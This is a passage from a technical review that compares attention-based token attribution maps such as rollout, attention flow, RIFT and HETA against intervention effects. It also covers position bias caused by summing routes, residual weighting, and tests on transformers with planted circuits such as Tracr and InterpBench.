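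AT2 has an advantage because it is tested with the same kind of ablation used to train it, but two other results suggest that this does not fully explain its performance. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two passages hidden among irrelevant ones. They kept only the passages that a map scored highest and asked the model again. Across 4,000 questions, AT2 improved the answers more than averaged attention or 32 ablations per question did. This experiment measured whether the new answers were correct, not whether AT2 could predict the effect of a mask.

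Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, also get much better results from attention than rollout does, without any training. Their map, MACS, takes the largest weight any head gives a token in each layer and multiplies these maxima across the layers. A minimum value for each layer prevents a single weak layer from reducing a token's score to almost zero.

Lan and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on 350 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from the SQuAD dataset and measured how well each map ranked the tokens of the answer above the rest of the paragraph. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one scored 0.113. Rollout reached 0.147 and MACS 0.601. When they replaced the largest weight in each layer with the average over heads, MACS still reached 0.570. Rollout also averages over heads, so averaging alone cannot explain its low score. The larger difference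 is that rollout adds up every route through the layers, while MACS follows only the direct attention from the answer position to each token.

A map can highlight the answer in the text without measuring what the model depends on, so this comparison is only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

### Single routes against all routes

Jin and colleagues made the most careful rank comparison. They measured the effects of replacing single tokens and fixed their main comparisons in advance. They used 576 new prompts, three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model. The synthetic prompts include one-step lookups, two-step lookups and a task in which each key appears twice with conflicting letters and the model has to give the first one. Another 128 prompts are SQuAD questions with one-word answers. The table gives the average within-prompt correlation between each map and the mean effect of two replacements.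 The last column shows how well the two replacements agree with each other.

| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Rollout | Attention flow | Token distance | Agreement of two replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step lookup | 283 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.11 | 0.62 |
| Two-step lookup | 34 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| First of two values | 131 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| SQuAD | 128 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.15 | 0.65 |

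Jin and colleagues divided the prompts into nine datasets by model and layout. RIFT's correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.68 across them, and no baseline exceeded 0.37 in any. RIFT scored higher in all 27 planned comparisons, by 0.23 to 0.88, and the lowest bound of any 95% interval was 0.16. Its correlations were roughly 60 to 75% of the noise ceiling of about 0.86 to 0.91, a good result for a map computed without using the answer.

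The resistance formula explains only part of RIFT's improvement over rollout and attention flow. Jin and colleagues also scored each token by the largest attention weight it receives from the answer position in any layer. This score's correlation was 0.03 to 0.20 below RIFT's, at about 0.38 to 0.60, and above rollout's in every dataset. The widest path, which scores a route by its weakest link, tied with RIFT in four of the nine datasets and was close behind in the others. These comparisons were not planned, but their results agree. All three scores improve greatly on rollout and attention flow, and none of them adds up all the routes. Adding routes favors early tokens, which have more of them.

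Kobayashi and colleagues take the lengths of the value vectors into account. When Jin and colleagues built RIFT's wires from those lengths instead of the weights alone, its correlation on the synthetic tasks stayed about the same, at 0.51–0.62. On SQuAD it fell from 0.68 to 0.57 for the Qwen3 model and from 0.67 to 0.65 for Llama. Gradient times input uses the answer as well as the vectors, but reached only 0.18–0.33 on the synthetic tasks.

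RIFT has not been shown to beat the strongest competitors, because the planned comparisons covered only maps that need no gradients, training or additional runs. Jin and colleagues did not test AT2 or HETA. AT2's published results can't be compared with RIFT's either, because AT2's evaluation used whole documents and answers of several sentences.

### Finding the passage or ranking its words

Much of RIFT's correlation on the synthetic tasks comes from distinguishing the relevant records from everything else. A score that only marks which tokens belong to those records reaches a correlation of 0.65–0.70, higher than RIFT's on any of the synthetic datasets. Among the remaining tokens, RIFT's correlation with the effects is 0.19–0.33. Noise in those effects limits the achievable correlation to about 0.67–0.78, so RIFT reaches between a quarter and a half of the maximum.

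This suggests that if RIFT highlights "river: M" in a prompt full of records, that record is very probably the one the answer depends on, but a slightly darker shade on "stone" than on some filler word means little.

On SQuAD, RIFT does more than locate the answer. A score that marks only the answer word and the nearby words from the question reached 0.61 for the Qwen3 model and 0.60 for Llama, both below RIFT. Among the other words, RIFT's correlations of 0.44 and 0.42 are a little over half the ceiling. In one typical prompt, the question is what type of animal onlookers claimed was piloting a boat. RIFT ranked "monkey" first and the word with the second-largest effect second, while token distance gave higher ranks to the last words of the paragraph. Across all SQuAD prompts, RIFT ranked the answer word first in 55 of 64 cases for Qwen3 and 60 of 64 for Llama, while no baseline did so in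 more than 13.

Jin and colleagues used only SQuAD questions that the model answered correctly, which were 72% of those tried for Qwen3 and 43% for Llama. The results on natural text therefore do not cover wrong answers, which a person debugging a model most wants to explain. A model that answers incorrectly may have combined several parts of the text or relied on something it learned in training. A single strong route may describe either process less well than it describes copying one word.

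The prompts are also short, with at most 307 tokens, the models have at most 4 billion parameters, and every answer is a single token. A context of 100,000 tokens would contain many more irrelevant tokens that a map could score highly, and these experiments don't measure how often that would happen.

### When a map agrees better than an intervention

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* reports higher correlations than RIFT's, and in larger models. The test uses 2,000 examples from three datasets of short texts, including everyday stories and biographies. For the tokens that each map ranks highest, the experimenters patch what these tokens contribute directly to the target position and measure how far the log-probability of the correct next token falls. They report the correlation between ranks and effects, and the average drop from patching the top five tokens:

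| Ranking | Correlation, GPT-J 6B | Correlation, Llama-3.1-70B | Top-5 drop, GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HETA | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.143 |
| Causal tracing | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.105 |
| HETA without its rollout | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.089 |
| Rollout | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.081 |
| Gradients | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.067 |

In the second row, causal tracing predicts the effects of interventions less well than HETA does, which is puzzling because causal tracing is itself an intervention. It usually involves adding noise to the input and then restoring saved activations one at a time. The paper's explanation is that causal tracing lacks HETA's curvature term, masking term and rollout. But a ranking by the reference effects themselves would have a correlation of 1 without any of these. Causal tracing must have measured something different from the patches in the test, or the measurements must have been very noisy.

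The two interventions probably measure different effects. If they were noisy repeats of the same measurement, with a correlation of 0.62, the best possible map would correlate with either of them at $\sqrt{0.62}$, or 0.79. HETA's 0.78 would then make it almost perfect, which is unlikely. If the interventions do measure different effects, 0.62 measures how well they agree, and HETA's lead shows only that it is closer to one of them.

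The experiment by Lan and colleagues contains a similar case. They masked tokens in the order each map ranked them, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and measured the difference in how much of the original response survived. MACS scored 0.315 and AttnLRP, a more complex gradient-based method, scored 0.323. Rollout scored 0.082. AtMan, which weakens the attention to one token at a time and records the effect, scored 0.055. AtMan does intervene on the model, but the effect of weakening one token may be a poor guide to the effect of masking many tokens together.

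The version of HETA in the third row of the table keeps both the masking term and the curvature term, yet it does only slightly better than plain rollout. This is evidence against the masking term as the explanation for HETA's lead.

HETA's correlation is hard to explain from those of its parts. If two unrelated rankings have correlations of 0.53 and 0.49 with the effects, a weighted sum of them can reach at most about 0.72, and less if the rankings overlap. However, HETA multiplies its parts instead of adding them. Its rollout also includes the value vectors, so that rollout may be much better than the plain version. The comparison has no row for HETA's rollout alone, which would show whether it is.

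The measured effects are also small. Patching all five of HETA's top tokens lowered the correct token's log-probability by 0.143, making that token only about 13% less likely. The patch changes only the tokens' direct effect on the target position, so any influence that travels through other positions remains. The correlations may therefore describe direct effects well but not the effect of changing the words themselves.

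Some of the paper's other figures are hard to interpret. One test joins a passage from a story to a passage from a science text that contains the answer. The paper's DSA score is the share of attribution on important tokens in the science passage minus the share on important tokens in the story. For HETA, the shares are non-negative and add up to at most 1, so its DSA cannot exceed 1. Yet the reported values for HETA run from 4.25 to 5.10, and the definition includes no rescaling to explain them. If they are percentages, 5.10 could mean that 52.6% of the attribution falls on the right passage and 47.4% on the wrong one, which would be a very modest success. In any case, DSA measures only whether a map points to the passage that contains the answer, not whether the model used that passage.

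The size of HETA's lead also depends very much on the test. On one dataset with GPT-J, HETA scored 10.3 on a measure of how much the output shifts when the input is disturbed according to the map's scores, and no other method scored above 2.05. On the same model and dataset, an ordinary deletion test gave HETA 0.60, the next-best method 0.59 and rollout 0.53. For Llama-3.1-70B, four of the competing methods have the same score on the first measure, to two decimal places, on all three datasets, which would be very unlikely for different texts.

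The paper reports a spread of 0.03 across examples for HETA's patching correlation. In Abnar and Zuidema's experiment, the spread across sentences was 0.24 for rollout. Longer texts would reduce the spread, but 0.03 looks more like the variation between repeated runs than between 2,000 different texts. Until another group repeats the patching test, HETA's 0.78 is weaker evidence than RIFT's lower figures, which come with a measured noise ceiling and a plan fixed beforehand.

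### Why the figures for rollout differ

Rollout appears in most of these studies, with very different results:

| Model | Texts | Compared with | Rollout's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer encoder | Single sentences | Blank-out | 0.71 |
| Six-layer encoder | Single sentences | Gradients | 0.54 |
| DistilBERT | Sentences with a sentiment | Gradients | 0.13 |
| GPT-J 6B and Llama-3.1-70B | Stories, biographies and related word pairs | Patching of direct contributions | 0.49 and 0.47 |
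| Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, up to 4B | Lookup prompts and Wikipedia paragraphs | Replacement | 0.03–0.37 |

Rollout has a built-in bias toward early tokens in a decoder but not in an encoder. The absence of this bias can explain why rollout did so well in the six-layer model, but not why it did so badly in DistilBERT, which is also an encoder.

In a decoder, rollout's bias helps when the important text comes early and hurts when it comes late. Jin and colleagues suggest this is why their results differ from the figure of about 0.5 in *HETA*, since the relevant record in their prompts can be anywhere. In their two-step prompts, the relevant records come right before the question, and rollout's correlation is −0.03, which fits this explanation. The layout of the filler had a smaller effect. For the Qwen3 base model, rollout's correlation was about 0.06 when half of the prompts had the filler in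 one block, and 0.15 when all of them had it spread between the records.

The choice of reference can even reverse the order of two maps on the same prompts. Besides replacing tokens, Jin and colleagues used gradients to measure how sensitive the model was to tiny changes in each token's vector. RIFT still led on most datasets, but rollout did as well or better for two of the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. These gradient results are weak evidence about the effect of swapping one word for another, but a study that used only gradients would have rated rollout more favorably.

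Jin and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues as one of the few earlier checks on rollout in decoders. In Lan and colleagues' paper, 0.147 measures how well rollout finds the answer, and 0.082 comes from the removal test. Neither score is comparable with 0.49, because the paper does not report a rank correlation with interventions.

The studies may have used different formulas for rollout. Abnar and Zuidema add the residual connection to each attention matrix before multiplying. Lan and colleagues write rollout as a product of the attention matrices and describe the residual connection as a common adjustment. In the three-token example from earlier, leaving out the residual connection changes the scores from (0.255, 0.355, 0.390) to (0.52, 0.42, 0.06), which reverses the order of the tokens.

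## Why maps that add up all routes favour early tokens

Early tokens in a decoder have many more routes to the answer than late ones, so rollout, attention flow and effective resistance tend to score them highly regardless of the text's content. For rollout, the strength of this bias depends heavily on the weight given to the residual connection. A theory published in 2026 suggests that the usual weight of one half is far too low.

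### Counting the routes

A route from a source at position $s$ to a target at position $t$ takes one step per layer. At each step, it stays where it is or moves to a later position. With $L$ layers, it passes through $L-1$ intermediate points, which can be at any positions from $s$ to $t$ as long as the route never goes back. The number of possible routes is

$$N(s,t)=\binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}$$

Three of the four models that Jin and colleagues tested have 28 layers. At that depth, the previous token has 28 routes to the target, and a token 100 positions back has about $3\times10^{27}$.

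The counting argument comes from *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024), which treats the attention weights as fixed and proves an upper limit on how sensitive the final vector is to each input token. The limit is proportional to the product of each route's link weights, summed over all routes. It therefore allows an early token to have more influence than a late one, but doesn't show that it does.

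The same paper also reports a failure in Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model, that fits the argument. The model was much worse at returning a 0 at the end of a long row of ones than a 0 at the start, and errors on the final 0 began at about 300 digits. Some of the bias towards early tokens may therefore come from the model itself, and a map that showed that part would be correct.

### The equal-weights proposition

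Jin and colleagues prove results for the case where every link has the same weight $c$ and there are at least two layers. Tokens then differ only in position, so the scores show how the number of routes affects each formula's output.

Each route has $L$ links, each with a resistance of $1/c$, so its total resistance is $L/c$ and RIFT gives every source token the same best-route score of $c/L$.

Attention flow grows linearly with distance. In the first layer, the source has $t-s+1$ links to positions that can still reach the target, so the flow is at most $c(t-s+1)$. The flow reaches this limit when, for each position $j$ from $s$ to $t$, an amount $c$ moves to $j$ in the first layer, stays there until the last layer, and then moves to $t$. These routes share no links, so they can all be full at once.

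Each route contributes $c^L$ to a token's rollout score. With $d=t-s$, the total is

$$c^L N(s,t)=c^L\,\frac{(d+1)(d+2)\cdots(d+L-1)}{(L-1)!}$$

The numerator has $L-1$ factors that contain $d$, so rollout grows as a polynomial of degree $L-1$. For 28 layers, that is degree 27.

| Distance from target | Best-route score | Attention flow | Rollout, in units of $c^{28}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $c/28$ | $c$ | 1 |
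| 1 | $c/28$ | $2c$ | 28 |
| 10 | $c/28$ | $11c$ | $3.5\times10^{8}$ |
| 100 | $c/28$ | $101c$ | $3\times10^{27}$ |

The inverse of effective resistance never falls as the source moves away from the target. It lies between the attention flow and the flow divided by $L$.

### Why equal weights are only a null model

A null model shows how a score behaves when only the factor under study affects it. The proposition isolates the number of routes, but real attention weights can't all be equal because each row has to add up to one. Position 2 divides its attention between two tokens, while position 200 divides the same total among 200.

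Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, studies a null model that respects this rule, in which position $i$ gives every available token a weight of $1/i$. Without a residual connection, one layer gives all three tokens in our example the same score. A second layer changes the scores to 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. In a very long text, the density of the scores after $L$ layers is

$$\rho_L(x)=\frac{1}{(L-1)!}\left(\ln\frac1x\right)^{L-1}$$

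where $x$ runs from 0 at the start of the text to 1 at the target. After two layers, the first 19% of the text already has half of the total score. The bias towards early tokens therefore survives when the rows add up to one, but its size changes.

Distance can change the order too. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that, as a model without residual connections gets deeper, all of a rollout's weight ends up on the first token. They then consider attention that falls by a factor of $e^{-m}$ for each additional position. Up to constant factors, the rollout score at distance $d$ is then the route count multiplied by $e^{-md}$, which peaks at a distance of about $(L-1)/(e^m-1)$. With 28 layers, the peak is about 257 positions back if each position cuts attention by about 10%, but only 16 positions back if each cuts it by 63%. Tokens beyond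 the peak score less despite having more routes.

### Position in real maps

Jin and colleagues correlated each map's scores with closeness to the answer. A negative value means that earlier tokens score higher. The table gives their results for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, on 192 exploration prompts each:

| Map | Correlation with closeness | Correlation with replacement effects |
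|---|---|---|
| Attention flow | −1.00 / −1.00 | −0.13 / 0.00 |
| Inverse effective resistance | −0.96 / −0.91 | −0.14 / −0.01 |
| The same with all weights equal | −1.00 / −1.00 | −0.13 / 0.00 |
| Rollout | −0.73 / −0.60 | 0.02 / 0.28 |
| Widest path | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.49 / 0.61 |
| RIFT | 0.19 / 0.09 | 0.59 / 0.62 |

Attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of the 384 new Qwen3 prompts for the main test. The bias toward early tokens was weaker in Llama, where attention flow's correlation with closeness ranged from −0.67 to −0.55. Rollout's correlations ranged from −0.91 to −0.54 across all datasets.

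The equal-weights proposition alone cannot explain such a perfect ordering, because real weights vary. But attention flow has another limit. Whatever reaches the target has to pass through its links in the last layer, and a source can use only the links from its own position onward. Its flow is therefore at most

$$\sum_{j=s}^{t} W^L_{tj}$$

where $W^L$ is the last layer's attention matrix with the residual connection added. Moving the source one position earlier adds another positive term to this sum. In the instruction-tuned 1.7B model, the flow was exactly equal to the limit. The tokens then have to come out in order of position, whatever the prompt contains.

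The replacement effects, in contrast, were almost unrelated to position. Their correlations with closeness ranged from −0.19 to 0.12 across the datasets. The experiment's design partly explains this, since the relevant record could be anywhere in most of the synthetic prompts.

The bias also grows with depth. Jin and colleagues recomputed the scores using only the first $k$ layers of the 1.7B models. For inverse effective resistance, the correlation with closeness was −0.50 at two layers and −0.79 at four, and it approached −1 at full depth. Attention flow followed nearly the same curve. Rollout's correlation fell from 0.59 at two layers to −0.66 at 28, while RIFT's stayed slightly positive throughout.

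Depth isn't the only cause. In a pilot study, Jin and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on similar lookup tasks and computed effective resistance in two ways. The correlation with closeness was −0.89 when the links were attention weights, but only −0.16 when each link measured how sensitive a layer's output at one position was to small changes at another. In the 1.7B models, the sensitivity links gave −0.99 and −0.98. Jin and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on how widely each token spreads its weight, because this determines how many routes carry a meaningful amount. One small pilot model is weak evidence for that, although the difference between its two graphs can't be due to depth.

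### Correcting for position

Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, propose dividing out the bias. They require every token to get the same score when all links are equal. The divisor printed in their paper is probably a slip, because it simplifies to the same number for every source and so would leave the ranking unchanged. By the proposition, the divisor that meets their requirement is $t-s+1$.

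Even this divisor would not fix attention flow in a model where the flow equals its last-layer limit. The residual connection gives the target's own link at least half the total weight, so the limit always lies between 0.5 and 1. After division, the score at distance $d$ lies between $0.5/(d+1)$ and $1/(d+1)$. A token 20 positions back would then always score higher than one 50 positions back, so the map would favour late tokens instead. Jin and colleagues did not test normalized versions of rollout or flow, so these could do better in models where the flow stays below the limit.

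### Measuring the residual weight

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, keep rollout's sum over all routes but drop the assumption that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. They replace $W^\ell$ with

$$R^\ell=(1-\lambda_\ell)I+\lambda_\ell A^\ell,\qquad \lambda_\ell=\frac{\lVert X'\rVert+\lVert U\rVert-\lVert X\rVert}{2\lVert X'\rVert}$$

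where $X$ holds the vectors entering the attention block, $U$ is the update it adds, and $X'=X+U$. The formula accounts for direction. If $X$ has length 100 and $U$ has length 1, $\lambda$ is about 0.010 when they point the same way, 0.005 when they are at right angles, and zero when they are opposed.

Small changes in $\lambda$ matter because their effects accumulate over the layers. For three tokens with evenly spread attention and 28 layers, rollout with $\lambda=0.5$ gives the first token 99.9% of the total. With $\lambda=0.01$, roughly what the vector lengths reported by Silva and colleagues would imply, the first token gets 9%, the middle token 8% and the last token 83%.

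Herasimchyk and colleagues identify three influences on this profile. Under fairly weak assumptions about the attention matrices, causal masking shifts weight towards the start as layers accumulate. Stronger residual connections and position encodings that favour nearby tokens keep it near the end. They also prove that in an infinitely deep model, all the weight ends up on the first token if the $\lambda$ values add up to infinity, as they do when each is fixed at one half. If the sum is finite, later tokens keep some of the weight.

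To test the theory, the researchers measured blank-out effects in ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They blanked out one token at a time in 256-token web texts and recorded the absolute change in the logit of the model's original prediction. They averaged these effects at each position over the texts and rescaled the resulting profile to sum to one. Then they computed the Wasserstein distance between this profile and the rollout profile. This distance is how far weight would have to move, on average, to turn one profile into the other, as a share of the text's length.

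The mean distance over the ten models was 0.10 for adaptive rollout, 0.63 for rollout with a fixed weight of one half, and 0.64 for rollout without a residual connection. A profile with all its weight on the first token would be about 0.64 away if the measured influence were, on average, 64% of the way through the text. The adaptive version did best in every model, with distances from 0.04 to 0.20. Its remaining error is fairly small, since the blank-out and gradient profiles were 0.06 apart on average.

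The way $\lambda$ is measured has a large effect. Using a simpler ratio of lengths that ignores direction raised the mean distance from the gradient profiles from 0.10 to 0.24. The advantage of measuring $\lambda$ over fixing it at one half also nearly disappears for some models on 2,048-token texts. For the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, the distance was 0.14 with the measured $\lambda$ and 0.15 with the fixed one.

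Stronger support comes from altering the models themselves. The experimenters multiplied every attention update by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models and predicted how the influence of the first and last 26 positions would change. All 24 predictions had the right direction, though four measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. Most changes were smaller than predicted, probably because later layers also responded to the rescaling.

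Chowdhury objects that a theory using $\lambda$ values from trained models can't show that the architecture alone causes the bias. He measures gradients in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model and finds a similar U-shaped profile. This matters more for explaining where the bias comes from than for choosing a map, since people draw maps of trained models.

### Average profiles and single prompts

The two sets of results seem to conflict because they measure different things. Herasimchyk and colleagues compare average profiles by position and find that rollout matches blank-out effects well. Jin and colleagues rank tokens within each prompt and find that maps that add up all routes reflect little more than position.

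A map can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose there are three prompts of three tokens each, and the answer depends on a single token whose position differs in each prompt. The effects are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so their average is the same at every position. A map that gives all tokens equal scores has a Wasserstein distance of zero from this average profile but doesn't identify which token matters in any prompt. A map with scores of (10, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) gives the right token the highest score in every prompt, but its average profile is 0.375 away from that of the effects.

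The adaptive rollout in the blank-out test could not have ranked tokens by content. For the five models whose position encoding is a fixed penalty for distance, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the content from the attention scores. For the other five, they averaged the attention matrices over the texts. Both methods give one fixed curve per model, so token 40 gets the same score in every text. This suits their stated aim of explaining systematic position bias rather than attributing a particular answer to tokens.

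The choice of tokens adds to the difference. Predicting the next word of ordinary text often depends on the last few words, which form one end of the U-shaped profile. Jin and colleagues score 12 tokens in each prompt, all from the records or the paragraph, so their test leaves out most of that end.

Jin and colleagues tested rollout only with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5, which may explain much of its poor result. With this value and 28 layers, the average route in the sum passes through attention 14 times, and routes that do so exactly once have about one ten-millionth of the total weight. But in their prompts, the best route from the token holding the answer nearly always moved just once. If $\lambda$ were 0.01 in every layer, routes with a single attention step would have 87% of the weight of all routes that pass through attention. Adding up all routes would then be close to adding up the target's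 direct attention to each token over the layers.

The deciding experiment would compute rollout and the best-route score from each prompt's own run, each once with a fixed residual weight of one half and once with measured $\lambda$ values. All four maps should use the same attention matrices, so that they differ only in the residual weight and the treatment of routes. The fixed curve from the structural theory would control for position. The relevant text should appear equally often at the start, middle and end of the prompts, and the experimenter should compare every map with the same replacement effects, both within prompts and as an average profile.

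If rollout with measured weights ranks tokens as well as RIFT does, the fixed one half was the problem, and adding up routes does little harm. If rollout matches the average profile but still ranks tokens poorly, adding up routes is the problem. RIFT would probably keep some of its lead, because it beat the target's average attention over the layers in eight of the nine datasets.

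## Tests on models whose mechanism is known in advance

Researchers can avoid relying on an intervention by testing maps where they already know the right answer, but "knowing the answer" can mean three different things:

| Known answer | What the researcher knows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence planted in the prompt | Which tokens contain the answer | How the model finds it, and what else it uses |
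| Circuit planted in the weights | Which components compute the output, and how | Whether ordinary models work in a similar way |
| Circuit found by patching | Which components mattered in earlier experiments | Whether those experiments found the whole mechanism |

Only a planted circuit gives an answer that depends neither on the map nor on the unknown habits of the model.

### Evidence planted in the prompt

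The researcher writes the records in a lookup prompt, such as "river: M", and so knows which tokens a map should highlight. Jin and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well several maps separate the words of the relevant records from the other scored words. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen relevant token scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so a perfect map scores 1 and a random one 0.5. Across the synthetic datasets, RIFT scored 0.95–0.99, rollout 0.58–0.73, attention flow 0.43–0.61 and token distance 0.39–0.57.

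RIFT is clearly the best of these at finding the record. But the labels come from the prompt, so the test shows where the answer was, not how the model computed it. Jin and colleagues included prompts that the model answered wrongly, which made up 14% of one dataset. On those prompts, a map gets a higher AUROC for highlighting the relevant record even if the model relied on another one.

The test also can't check the mechanism that RIFT's routes suggest. For the letter that answers the question, RIFT's best route usually moves to the final position at one layer. In the synthetic Qwen3 prompts, this was layer 20 of 28 in the two smaller models and layer 25 of 36 in the larger one, and 87% of the routes moved at that layer. In Llama, the most common layer accounted for only 51%. Jin and colleagues call this a candidate for the layer where the model reads the answer, but they have not tested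 it by intervention. A map whose routes moved at a different layer, such as layer 5, could give the same tokens the same scores and so have the same AUROC.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

A researcher can know how a model computes its answer by writing the mechanism directly into the weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a decoder-only transformer that runs the program.

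The programs use RASP, a language whose operations match what a transformer can do. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, like a feedforward block. A select-aggregate operation moves information between positions, like an attention head. "Select" compares pairs of positions to mark which positions each one reads from, and "aggregate" averages the values there. If the values are 10, 20 and 30 and a position selects the first two, it receives 15.

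The compiler works in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph with one node per operation.
2. It works out which values each operation can produce. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the length of the input are limited.
3. It turns each elementwise operation into a feedforward block and each select-aggregate operation into an attention head. The selection determines the head's query and key matrices, and the averaging determines its value and output matrices.
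4. It assigns these parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, so that no variable interferes with another.
6. It combines the parts into ordinary weight matrices.

### The fraction of tokens equal to x

The main example in *Tracr* is a program that computes, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". A feedforward block marks each token 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise. An attention head then averages the marks over all positions up to the current one. The compiled model also contains an attention block at the start and a feedforward block at the end that do nothing, because attention and feedforward blocks have to alternate in a transformer.

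Suppose the input is "x a c x c", leaving out the special start token that Tracr adds. Two of the five tokens are "x", so the output at position 5 is 0.4. The head gives each token a weight of 0.2, so the correct attention map is uniform. Replacing an "x" with "a" lowers the output to 0.2. Replacing an "a" or a "c" with "x" raises it to 0.6, but replacing "a" with "c" changes nothing.

The table compares these effects with several maps calculated for this example:

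| | x | a | c | x | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in the working head | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value-vector length in that head | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Rollout | 0.214 | 0.164 | 0.139 | 0.123 | 0.360 |
| RIFT | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.087 | 0.086 | 0.300 |
| Change if another non-x letter replaces the token | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Change if "x" replaces the token | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
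| Change if attention to the token is cut | −0.15 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.15 | +0.1 |

The attention map and the replacements give different results, but both are correct. The attention map shows that the head reads all five positions, which it must do because any of them could hold an "x". A replacement shows the effect of changing one token to another specific token. The lengths of the value vectors exactly match the results of the first kind of replacement, but they don't show that changing an "a" to an "x" would matter.

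The uniform map would fail a rank comparison. Its scores are all tied, so their Spearman correlation with any other scores is undefined, and tiny rounding errors in the weights would put them in an arbitrary order. With random replacements from the letters x, a and c, each "x" would have an average absolute effect of 0.2 and each other token 0.1. The map would miss this difference because it depends on what the tokens are, not on where the head reads.

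Rollout and RIFT, however, make a real error. The program treats all five positions alike, but both maps score the last token far above the one before it. They give half of each layer's weight to the residual connection, which carries the last token forward in dimensions that the output doesn't use. That token can affect the output only through the attention head. Both maps also count the idle attention block, which adds nothing to the residual stream. The calculation assumes that this block's query and key matrices are all zeros, so its softmax spreads attention evenly. Counting that attention makes rollout's scores fall from the first token to the fourth.

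Replacing tokens would also reveal this error, because changing either "c" to "x" has the same effect. But only someone who knows the program can say which features of the map caused the error.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

Unlike trained models, compiled models have mostly zero weights and activations. They also give each variable its own dimensions, whereas trained models seem to pack many variables into shared dimensions. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, therefore use compiled models as templates and train new networks to follow the same circuits. Of the 86 models in their collection, InterpBench, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the circuit behind the Mary and John task. The paper's main evaluation covers 16 of these 85.

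The training relies on activation patching. It swaps in an activation from a second input, makes the same swap in the matching part of the compiled model, and penalizes any difference between the two outputs.

This earlier method can leave nodes outside the circuit that affect the output. Suppose a circuit has one node, which computes $3x+2$, and the network has two spare nodes that add $x$ and $-x$. The spare nodes cancel out, so the network gives the right output, and replacing the circuit node's value with its value from another input also works as it should. But if $x$ is 1 and the first spare node takes its value from an input where $x$ is 2, the output rises from 5 to 6.

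Gupta and colleagues close the loophole with a second penalty:

$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ M(b\mid U\leftarrow s)\big)$$

Here $M$ is the network, $b$ and $s$ are the two inputs, $U$ is a component outside the circuit, and $y_b$ is the correct output for $b$. The penalty is smallest when swapping $U$ leaves the output correct. A third term rewards correct answers when no component is swapped. The networks have up to four attention heads per layer, more than most of the programs need, so that some heads lie outside the circuit.

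Gupta and colleagues trained the networks until the networks passed every swap test on the validation data, inside and outside the circuit. They then measured how often swapping each component changed the output. Components outside the circuit had little effect in the strictly trained networks, but some had large effects in networks trained without the second penalty.

The result also held when activations were replaced with averages, but not when they were replaced with zeros. The paper accepts that this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", although the discrepancy also fits the view that zeroing is unreliable. The difference could arise because the second penalty allows a component outside the circuit to add the same amount on every input, and zeroing would remove that constant.

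### What planted circuits have shown about discovery methods

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main models to test five methods for finding circuits, scoring each by how well it separated the links inside a circuit from those outside it. ACDC, which patches links one by one and discards those that hardly matter, beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the model's components. A randomly chosen ACDC result would be better than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing result about 74% of the time ($p\approx0.0004$). An earlier comparison, which used mostly circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown which of the two methods was better.

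Attribution patching, the gradient approximation that Syed and colleagues applied to links, did poorly. A version that averages gradients over several steps between the two inputs did not differ significantly from ACDC. That result, across 16 models, is weak evidence for Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that this version is as good as ACDC.

They suggest that attribution patching failed because the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until every swap test was perfect. A gradient-based token map might fail on these models for the same reason. Such a failure would be weak evidence about the map's accuracy on an ordinary language model.

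Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, test methods for locating circuits on both a network with a planted circuit and ordinary models. They train the first on the Mary and John task, following InterpBench's method, and report the AUROC over its links. They don't know which links are correct in the ordinary models, so they keep a small share of the links, patch the rest with activations from a second prompt, and measure how much of the original logit difference remains. Attribution and mask-learning methods locate circuits best among the several kinds tested, which include information flow routes. The benchmark scores components and links, but not the influence of input tokens.

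### How realistic planted circuits are

The main objection to planted circuits is that a map could be accurate on them but wrong about real language models, or the reverse. Lindner and colleagues concede that their compiled models are "not necessarily realistic", though training could in principle produce the same weights. They also compress some models by learning a projection of the residual stream into fewer dimensions. Gupta and colleagues reply that compression leaves the structure unchanged and that all-zero components stay in the model.

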